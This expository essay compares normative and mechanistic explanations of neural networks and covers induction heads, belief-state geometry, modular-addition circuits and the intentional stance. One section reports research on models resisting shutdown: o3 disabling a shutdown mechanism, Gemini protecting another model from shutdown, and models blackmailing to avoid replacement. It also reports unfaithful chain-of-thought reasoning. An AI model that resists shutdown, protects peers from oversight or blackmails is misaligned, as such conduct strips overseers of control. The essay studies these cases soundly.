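Take the sequence A B A B A C A B A. A is the most frequent symbol, with five appearances out of nine, so a predictor based on symbol frequencies would favour another A. But A has been followed by B three times and by C once, so a predictor based on pairs would give B about 75%. (Both figures leave out the small correction that a prior adds.)

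All the networks began by predicting from symbol frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised. With more, they abruptly learned to generalise from pairs, though some later switched to memorising.

#### Two ways to use a sequence

The circuit for generalising from pairs is a form of induction head that finds every earlier copy of the current symbol and averages what followed. The normative account implies that a network matching this predictor needs information about pairs, and the circuit collects it.

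Memorising uses a different circuit. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair $(s_{i-1}, s_i)$ into a code $\lambda$, the second attention layer averages the codes over the whole sequence, and the last block of the network combines the average with the current symbol:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Gibson and colleagues call the average $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it indicates which chain the sequence comes from. When they patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. They also trained linear decoders on the vector, and the results suggest that it encodes the posterior over the training chains rather than the pair frequencies themselves. The memorising predictor needs that posterior to weight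 the chains, so here the Bayesian account matches an internal quantity as well as the output.

The match between optimum and mechanism is looser for generalising. The researchers built a smaller network that could form task vectors but not induction heads. It came close to the same optimal generalising predictor when it was trained on enough chains and its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. A full transformer also went through all four strategies when they forced its second attention layer to average evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming. Two mechanisms can therefore approach the same optimum on the same task, so showing that a network generalises optimally doesn't reveal which one it has.

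#### What sets the thresholds

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold, near 94 chains, to a race between memorisation and the induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head forms at about the same time regardless, and whichever circuit gets ahead receives more of the later training. The definition of the best predictor does not explain why the threshold should be near 94.

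They tested this by slowing the learning of the induction head without changing the data or the architecture. The threshold roughly doubled. With 150 chains, a network would presumably now memorise directly instead of generalising first, even though the best predictions had not changed. When they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Chance also mattered near the threshold. Among 64 networks with different random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. By the retraining criteria set out earlier, these results suggest that optimality does not fully explain which strategy appears.

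Above a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, the networks seem never to memorise. The researchers estimated this threshold from how long memorising took, which grew roughly as $1/(7{,}000 - K)^2$ for $K$ chains. On that curve, going from 3,000 chains to 6,000 makes memorising take 16 times as long. Another method gave about 5,000, and both figures are extrapolations. In the smaller network, removing one layer from the part that decodes the task vector cut the threshold by a factor of ten, which suggests that limited capacity is the reason for it. The urn formula also allows for networks that never switch to memorising, but there the reason is that the two predictors' losses become almost equal.

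#### Why a losing strategy appears first

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found a more surprising relationship between circuits in the image-labelling task. Their two-layer networks were given two labelled images and had to label a third. The networks eventually used a hybrid strategy, which looks for the label paired with the third image's character during training, but only among the labels given with the first two images. It ignores which image each label is attached to.

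Both strategies use the second layer in almost the same way. Early on, the two layers form an induction head. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own positions instead of the previous ones, and the same second layer carries out the hybrid strategy. To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into networks saved earlier in training. Networks saved after the first stage behaved just as they had with their original second layer, including those from the period when they learned from context.

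This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a network learned slowly by itself but quickly with a second layer borrowed from a finished hybrid network. The researchers summarised the relationship in a small model, which in simplified notation has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(E_{\text{copy}}(a,b,c) + \mu\big)\times E_{\text{hybrid}}(d,b,c) + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

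Each $E$ is the error of one strategy. Both strategies need $b$ and $c$, which represent the shared second layer. $a$ and $d$ represent the first layer's two roles, and the last term penalises having both at once. The hybrid is slower to learn because $d$ contains more numbers. If $\mu$ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, so copying appears first and then fades. If $\mu$ is zero, copying is just as good in the end, and it should stay.

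Copying may be at a disadvantage because it requires the network to match two different drawings of the same character. The model led the researchers to test this by showing exactly the same drawing twice, which removed the possible disadvantage, and in-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network. Which strategy can reach the lower loss is a normative consideration, and it helps explain where training ends up. The shared layer explains why training passes through the other strategy on the way, which nobody could have worked out from the losses of the finished strategies.

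### The geometry of beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple one that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The probabilities they give to the hidden states form their belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it after each token $x$:

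$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities, $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

At the start, all three states are equally likely and the chance of a 0 is 50%. After the tokens 1 and 0, the next token must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability, so the chance of a 0 is again 50%. The two cases give the same next-token prediction but different beliefs about the state. If the next token is a 0, a reader who had seen nothing before it now expects a 1 with probability 67%, while a reader who had seen 1 and 0 is certain of a 1. A network that stored only its next-token prediction would lose this difference.

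That is the basis of the normative prediction about internals:

1. Two histories that lead to different beliefs about the whole future will call for different predictions at some point.
2. A predictor that discards the difference will sometimes predict badly later.
3. So a network that predicts as well as possible should keep the two histories distinct, even while their next-token predictions agree.

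The argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries only its current state forward. A transformer can attend to the whole sequence, so it could in principle recompute a distinction later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

#### The fractal in the activations

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For one process, Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from this process and used linear regression to look for the triangle in its 64-dimensional activations. They found a plane on which the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

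A regression with so many dimensions might produce the desired shape from any data, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal emerged only gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the shape collapsed to a point.

Beliefs and next-token predictions have almost the same geometry for Mess3, so that process can't show which of them a transformer represents. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2$ of 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). The belief geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers.

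The theory therefore predicted a detailed internal structure that the training objective doesn't specify, which is more than most normative accounts predict. But the prediction that the structure would be *linear* doesn't follow from optimality. Shai and colleagues report that a transformer with hand-set weights solves the second task perfectly without a linear map of the beliefs. They did not test whether the networks use the structure to update beliefs.

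#### Adding the limits of attention

Bayes' rule updates one belief into the next, token by token. A transformer's attention layer instead processes all positions at once, and each head can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best update would look like under that restriction. Their answer for position $d$ is

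$$\bar{r} = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\,T^{|z_s}\,T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $T^{|z_s}$ updates it on the single token $z_s$, and $T^{\,d-s}$ lets the effect fade as the hidden state moves on. In words, the head starts from the base rates and adds the correction that each earlier token would justify if it were the only evidence.

The two-urn problem, where the hidden state never changes, shows how adding a separate correction for each ball differs from Bayes' rule. One red ball raises the probability of the 80% red urn from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. After two red balls, Bayes' rule gives 0.94, but adding two corrections of 0.3 gives 1.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so some part of the network after the attention layer has to fix the result.

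One-layer transformers trained on Mess3 followed this pattern. After attention, the activations formed a different fractal from that of ideal beliefs. The correct one appeared only after the next block, which can perform non-linear operations. The equation also gives the attention pattern. If $x$ is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, the weight on a token should be multiplied by $1 - 3x$ with each step back. In a network trained with $x$ at 0.15, the weight shrank by about 45% per step, as predicted, and hardly depended on which tokens appeared.

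Piotrowski and colleagues say the intermediate fractal was unexpected before they had this theory, so they did not predict it in advance. But their limit is less open to abuse than the limits in some models of human cognition, because they took it from the known structure of attention and the process that generated the data fixes the rate of decay.

#### Belief states in larger models

Later work has studied larger networks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the hidden Markov models themselves, so these were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, after which linear probes could recover the belief state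 with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

The researchers also edited the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the edited belief was still appropriate, and became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief. This partly tests whether the network uses the information the probes identified, which the earlier study did not test.

Qwen3.5-9B's predictions, however, were typically only about as accurate as those of a simple model based on the last three to five letters. The probes suggest that the models encode information about the belief state that their output doesn't fully reflect, and predictions decoded from the middle of the models were often better than the final ones. Someone who judged these models by their behaviour alone would underestimate how closely their internals match the optimum.

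*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered a teacher model through a ring of eight hidden states as it wrote, then trained a student on the text. A probe recovered a noisy version of an ideal observer's beliefs from the student's activations. A comparison model that had seen the eight states equally often, but had not learned how they follow one another, scored only about 0.08 lower in $R^2$. Most of what the probe recovered may therefore come from the student recognising the current state rather than updating a belief over time.

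The theory has also produced a new structural prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that an ideal observer of two interacting agents can keep a separate belief about each, provided the two start out uncorrelated. It also reports that transformers trained on such interactions do represent the two beliefs separately and rely on them.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition has one right answer for each pair of numbers, unlike the urn and belief-state tasks, where the best solution is a set of probabilities. The task is to add two numbers, starting again from zero on reaching a fixed total, as clocks do at 12. With a total of 113, there are 12,769 pairs, and a table listing the answers is as correct as any other method, so we can't predict anything about a network's internals from correctness alone.

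Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), worked out how a one-layer transformer had solved it after training on 30% of the pairs. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. On an ordinary clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network gets the combined angle from the standard identity

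$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. The frequency $w$ determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. A single slow frequency would hardly be enough, since the number next to the right answer would score 0.998 against 1. The network combines a handful of frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. These waves are Fourier components, and removing the important ones ruined the network's performance.

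#### Clocks and pizzas

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks also learn another circuit. They call Nanda's method the clock and the alternative the pizza. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, and that of 12 and 2 towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock face, and 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so the network can give the same answer for opposite slices of the pizza.

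The two algorithms can give the same answer for every input, but their scores differ. In the pizza algorithm, the strength of the signal at each frequency is proportional to $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert$. The signal fades when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, and other frequencies have to make up for it. The clock algorithm's signal does not fade in this way. Researchers could therefore tell the algorithms apart from their scores without opening the network, but not from their answers alone. How well behaviour identifies the algorithm thus depends partly on how much of that behaviour researchers measure.

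With the same task and optimum throughout, Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes in architecture could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several copies of an algorithm side by side.

#### A norm that predicts the waves

One can still derive the waves from an argument about what is best, if the best network must do more than answer correctly. In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023), Depen Morwani and colleagues looked for the network with the largest margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. They fixed the total size of the weights, because scaling them up would increase the margin without limit. For a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, they proved that each hidden unit in the largest-margin solution responds to a single frequency.

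Squaring helps explain why waves are useful. A unit that receives $\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)$ and squares it produces the term $2\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, which is one of the products in the identity above.

The derivation predicts the kind of feature, but not every detail of every network. The best solution uses all 56 frequencies, whereas Nanda's transformer relied on only a few. The networks differ in architecture, and the proof uses a particular measure of weight size. The derivation also leaves open why training should find the largest margin. Theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, the best weights approach the largest margin as a penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, but gradient descent need not reach the best weights.

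In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. Each frequency gives a rough clue of this kind, and the network combines the clues. If this is right, the two networks use different operations but share an algorithm at a coarser level of description, so whether they have "the same mechanism" depends on the level of detail at which they are compared.

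### What the optimum could predict

Belief-state geometry is the clearest case in which the norm predicted a network's internals. To predict optimally, a network must respond differently to histories with different futures, so researchers knew which distinctions to look for. The posterior in the memorising circuit and the beliefs in the Bayes-trained flight model are similar successes, though the evidence that the flight model uses its beliefs is partial and varies between language models.

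In two other cases, the norm made useful predictions only after researchers had added limits. Bayes' rule alone gives the wrong fractal for the activations after attention, so they added the form of attention as a limit. Correct addition alone gives no reason to expect waves, so they added a limit on the size of the weights. Researchers can inspect both properties in the networks, but a theorist still has to justify the choice of limit, especially where different measures of weight size might favour different solutions.

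In other cases, the norm fitted only the behaviour. It was consistent with both an induction head and a task vector, with both the clock and pizza algorithms, and with both updating round by round and combining the evidence at the end. It also could not explain why in-context learning comes before the hybrid strategy that replaces it. In each case, the alternatives preserve the information the task requires but process it differently. An argument from optimality is therefore a better guide to what a network must keep track of than to the operations it performs.

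## Explaining a language model by its beliefs and goals

Most people who use language models explain a model's behaviour as they would a person's, by what it believed and wanted, rather than by circuits or Bayesian predictors. This explanation is also normative, because it presents the act as sensible for anyone with that belief and goal. The researchers who studied the urn networks knew the task and had made the data themselves, but someone who explains a language model this way usually has to infer both the belief and the goal from what the model does.

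In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He contrasted this with the physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means predicting that a thing will work as designed. With the design stance, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The intentional stance works well for chess, where it typically narrows the many legal moves to about half a dozen that a sensible opponent might make.

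Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in abundance really has beliefs. He also saw how easily the stance could become empty. For example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Dennett replied that the stance has to give us predictions we couldn't otherwise have made. He accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict someone's behaviour about equally well, but thought this hardly mattered in practice for human beings. It may matter more for language models, whose aims are less familiar to us.

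### One answer, three motives

Suppose a user writes, "Venus has two moons, doesn't it?", and a language model agrees. Venus has no moons. At least three pairs of belief and goal explain the answer equally well, but they predict different answers if somebody opens several new conversations and simply asks how many moons Venus has:

| What the model believes | What it wants | Answer to the neutral question |
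|---|---|---|
| Venus has two moons | To tell the truth | Always two |
| Venus has no moons | To please the user | Always none |
| It has no idea, but the user probably knows | To tell the truth | Varies, or "I don't know" |

If the model always answers "none", only the second pair in the table fits its answers, though unlisted pairs may fit too. For example, the model may have taken the remark for the start of a science-fiction story and wanted to play along.

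Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem formally. A planner $p$ turns a goal, or reward function, $R$ into a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner includes all the agent's errors and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs satisfy this equation. A model that tries to please its users and always succeeds gives the same answers as one that tries to annoy them and always pleases them by mistake. The answers alone can't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. A preference for simple explanations doesn't generally solve the problem either, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes in summarising Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

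Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer people's preferences from their choices. They point out that one can fit any pattern of choices perfectly by making the reward for each action the logarithm of how often the agent chooses it. If a model agrees with its users 80% of the time, its reward is −0.22 for agreeing and −1.61 for disagreeing, and the standard formula for noisy choice turns these numbers back into 80% and 20%. This amounts to saying that the model agrees because it likes agreeing exactly as much as is needed to fit the data, which is the same kind of explanation as saying that the lectern stays put because it wants to.

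If an agent's goal is known, researchers can infer its beliefs from its choices. For example, professional tennis players want to win, so researchers have used the directions of their serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. If the goal is unknown, observing the same agent in different environments can help identify it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, in models of this kind, behaviour in two environments is enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them.

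### Inferring one degree of belief from many answers

A researcher can give a language model a goal by stating it in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) to test whether a single degree of belief could account for many different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than another.

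For each case, the model received 16 questions, each asked separately. Three asked how likely the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision questions used three equivalent wordings. One was an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third was a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. The break-even probability is 20% in all three, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1.

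Let $z$ be the model's degree of belief that the event is true, and $\tau$ the break-even probability in the prompt. For these twelve decisions, one version of Smolin and Wilder's formula is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)\big], \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's general leaning towards yes or no, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief. If $\alpha$ is 0, $\beta$ is 3 and the break-even point is 20%, a model with a belief of 30% answers yes 83% of the time, and one with a belief of 10% answers yes 8% of the time.

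The formula has to be this restrictive because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any set of answers if the formulas were flexible enough. In their main analysis, each question has its own constants, but a stronger belief always makes the answer "yes" more likely.

They estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested them on another. In the new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered about 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60–90% of the variance. In a harder test, they predicted decisions in cases with a wording, an area, or both that they had not used to estimate the constants. The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker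 ones.

Smolin and Wilder set no pass mark, and more capable models generally score higher. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closer than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B to using the break-even points in the prompts as its decision thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Allowing a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

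This is a much better case than the lectern, because the inferred belief predicts decisions the researchers hadn't seen. But it doesn't show how the models produce those decisions, and Smolin and Wilder don't claim that it does. They infer only that the models decide as if they held the belief, whereas the researchers in the flight-recommendation study decoded beliefs from activations and edited them. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write "about 15%", compare that with the 20% in the prompt, and decide consistently, even if it had no settled degree of belief before it began to write. And because most of the prompts stated the goal, the results are weak evidence about what goals a model has when it isn't given one.

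### A model that would not shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow a shutdown. Many people saw this as self-preservation.

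Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested another explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept being shut down, and it may not have known which instruction took priority. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
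|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how defiant the model was, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

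The last condition is the most informative because it kept the original instructions and changed only the timing. A model that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before. Gemini did not resist in any of the 1,000 runs, so the true rate in that condition is probably below 0.3%. The results with the clearer prompt are harder to interpret, because a clear order might override a weak wish to survive without removing it. That prompt also explained how to comply, which Gemini had been confused about in some runs. The DeepMind team does not rule out a mild preference for survival, and it notes that Gemini often suspected a test.

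Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance, but some models still resisted. The DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. Palisade's researchers agree that a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour and say they never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive.

In the online discussion of the DeepMind study, one critic argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people should worry about, since almost any goal is harder to reach once the model is off. An investigator replied that if a goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it, which is not true of a goal the model carries between contexts. They disagreed mainly about how much danger the behaviour indicated, not about what happened in the experiment.

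The result doesn't extend to every case of resistance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. According to one of the researchers, the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task, so such an emphasis can't explain the behaviour. But the behaviour doesn't show that Gemini was loyal to the other model, since it might have been playing a part that the scenario suggested.

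### What a model's stated reasoning adds

The DeepMind team found its explanation partly by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. In 89% of the cases where Gemini did not comply at once despite the advance instruction, its chain of thought included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This was a good reason to test whether the instructions were confusing, but it did not by itself show that confusion caused the behaviour.

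A model's reasoning may leave out what changed its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

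According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the written text. The text must determine the answer and include everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, and the model must use the text. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes whatever the model called decisive. Suppose a model recommends screening a 70-year-old man and writes that his age was decisive. If it still recommends screening when the patient is 35 and otherwise the same, its stated reason was probably wrong.

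Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this in a scenario where models blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The researchers had the models rewrite their chain of thought from selected points, rather than just deleting sentences, because a model may make a deleted point again later. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the decision to blackmail, so they are weak evidence of a wish to survive, even though they look like confessions of one. The result doesn't rule out such a wish, since a motive could act without appearing in the text.

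Other reasoning does affect a model's later answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A model's degree of belief may therefore depend partly on the particular conversation and not just on the model's weights.

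*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal states as the text develops. It reports that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how meaning changes across the layers, not at any single layer. If such comparisons are reliable, they could help show when to take a model's stated motive seriously.

### When a motive explains something

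Suppose someone says that the model agreed with the user's false remark about Venus because it wanted to please the user. This explains the agreement, rather than just redescribing it, only if it predicts new cases. If the claim is right, the model should also agree with other false remarks on subjects where it answers neutral questions correctly, and more readily when the user seems attached to the mistake.

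The claim also has to explain the model's behaviour better than other motives would. A model that agrees because it trusts the user should agree more often with an astronomer than with a child, while a model that wants to please has no such reason to treat them differently.

Finally, whoever makes the claim should be able to name a change that would alter the behaviour. It would be better to change what pleases the user without telling the model what to do. For example, the user might mention that she lost a quiz last week because her friends were too polite to correct her. If the model still agrees that Venus has two moons, it probably isn't trying to please her. Asking the model to correct mistakes would be a worse test, because a model that merely follows instructions would also start correcting her.

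## Which standards both kinds of explanation can share

The tests for a language model's supposed motives would also work for the urn formula or an induction head, so normative and mechanistic explanations seem to share at least some standards. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about how much the standards overlap. Some hold every explanatory model to a mechanistic standard. Others think explanations of *why* have their own standards, and a third group wants to judge both kinds of explanation together.

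### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, instead of redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Their requirement has two parts:

1. The model's variables match things in the mechanism, such as components, activities or features of its organisation.
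2. The mathematical relations among the variables match causal relations among the components.

The best argument for the mapping requirement is that many different models can fit the same behaviour. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, holds that researchers need a way to pick out the models that capture how a system works, and that the requirement provides one. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve cell offers some support. It described how the cell's membrane lets more or less sodium and potassium through as its voltage changes, but Hodgkin and Huxley could not say what in the membrane was responsible. Researchers only later discovered the channels that open and close. Kaplan and Craver regard the original model as at best a sketch of a mechanism.

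By their standard, the urn formula doesn't explain anything yet, because nobody has found a part of the network that corresponds to the log odds. The Bayesian account of the Markov-chain networks does better, because the task vector seems to contain the posterior over the training chains. The standard would divide normative accounts by whether someone has found their variables inside the network.

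One objection is that we can test a model without locating its parts. Mechanists distinguish guesses from well-confirmed models, rough models from accurate ones, and descriptions from explanations. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf argues that all three distinctions also apply to models that mention no parts. For example, we might say that a child can divide because she can copy numbers, multiply and subtract. This explanation cites abilities of the whole child and leaves open where in her brain anything happens. A separate test might still show that it is wrong because she can't multiply and has memorised the answers.

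Weiskopf also points to useful models with parts that can't exist. For example, Hummel and Biederman's model of object recognition includes links that carry signals infinitely fast. Zednik replies that such a part may help researchers understand one cause while hiding others. He expects researchers to replace it once they want to predict finer details, such as exact reaction times. He may be right, but this is a forecast, and it implies that some current models don't meet the requirement.

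Another objection is that if mapping makes a model explanatory, then more mapping should make it more explanatory, and the best explanation would include every detail. For a neural network, that would be the complete record of its arithmetic, which wouldn't help anyone understand it. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he is committed to "the more details the better", and accepts that researchers have good practical reasons for leaving details out. Critics think the reasons are not only practical, because details can hide what different systems have in common.

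Much also depends on what counts as a mapping. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes a mathematical model that she considers explanatory even though it doesn't fit the mechanist framework. Cao (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argues that certain neural network models of the brain qualify as mechanistic, given the right notion of mapping. A looser notion lets more models qualify, but Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task.

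### Separate standards for separate questions

Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes the case for separate standards with an example from vision. Some neurons respond strongly to a bar at one angle, such as a vertical bar. If a horizontal bar appears on top of it, the response drops, even though the neuron's own input is the same as before. In 1992 David Heeger explained this with an equation that divides each neuron's input by the activity of the whole neighbourhood. In simplified form, it is

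$$R_i = \frac{E_i}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j E_j}$$

Here $R_i$ is the neuron's response, $E_i$ is the drive from its own input, the sum covers this neuron and its neighbours, and $\sigma^2$ is a constant. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10 and the vertical bar gives the neuron a drive of 10. With the other neurons silent, the response is 10/20, or 0.50. If the horizontal bar also gives a neighbouring neuron a drive of 10, the first neuron's response falls to 10/30, or 0.33.

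Two years later, Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed a mechanism for this division, which they called normalisation. The mechanism relied on a kind of inhibition that a drug can block, but when researchers applied the drug, the response still dropped. This result counted against the proposed mechanism, though the equation continued to fit the data. Researchers have since found the same equation useful for the retina, the fly's sense of smell, attention and other systems, which apparently carry out the division in different ways.

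In 2012 Carandini and Heeger concluded that normalisation is widespread because it is useful, and that no common mechanism accounts for it. One of its uses is to reduce redundancy between neurons. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to look alike, so neurons that each responded only to their own part of the image would carry much the same information. In simulations, normalisation made their responses more independent. Efficient-coding explanations like this one show why a computation suits the task. Chirimuuta argues that we shouldn't hold them to the mapping requirement, because studying any one mechanism more closely would not reveal the feature that all these systems share.

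Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, replies that the prevailing interpretation of such models is mechanistic. Zednik goes further and treats *why* as one of the questions a full mechanistic explanation answers, since researchers have to study a mechanism's surroundings to find out what it does. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation". Zednik and Chirimuuta both think that studying the task adds something that studying the parts does not.

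Chirimuuta defends efficient coding as a separate kind of explanation, but she does so with a criterion that mechanists also accept, which limits how separate the standards can be. The criterion, from the philosopher James Woodward, is that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In one of her examples, neurons in the visual cortex respond to small striped patches, and their responses carry information about both where something is and how fine its pattern is. Efficient coding predicts that if the brain needed only the position, these neurons would respond to patches of a different shape.

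### Levels that constrain one another

Bechtel and Shagrir want to keep Marr's levels distinct but use all of them. They discuss Marr's theory of how vision finds edges, on which the visual system computes the second derivative of brightness across an image, or how quickly the change in brightness is itself changing. The second derivative passes through zero where brightness changes most sharply. Looking at neurons might reveal this computation but not its purpose. The purpose becomes clear from a fact about the world, that sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the edges of objects.

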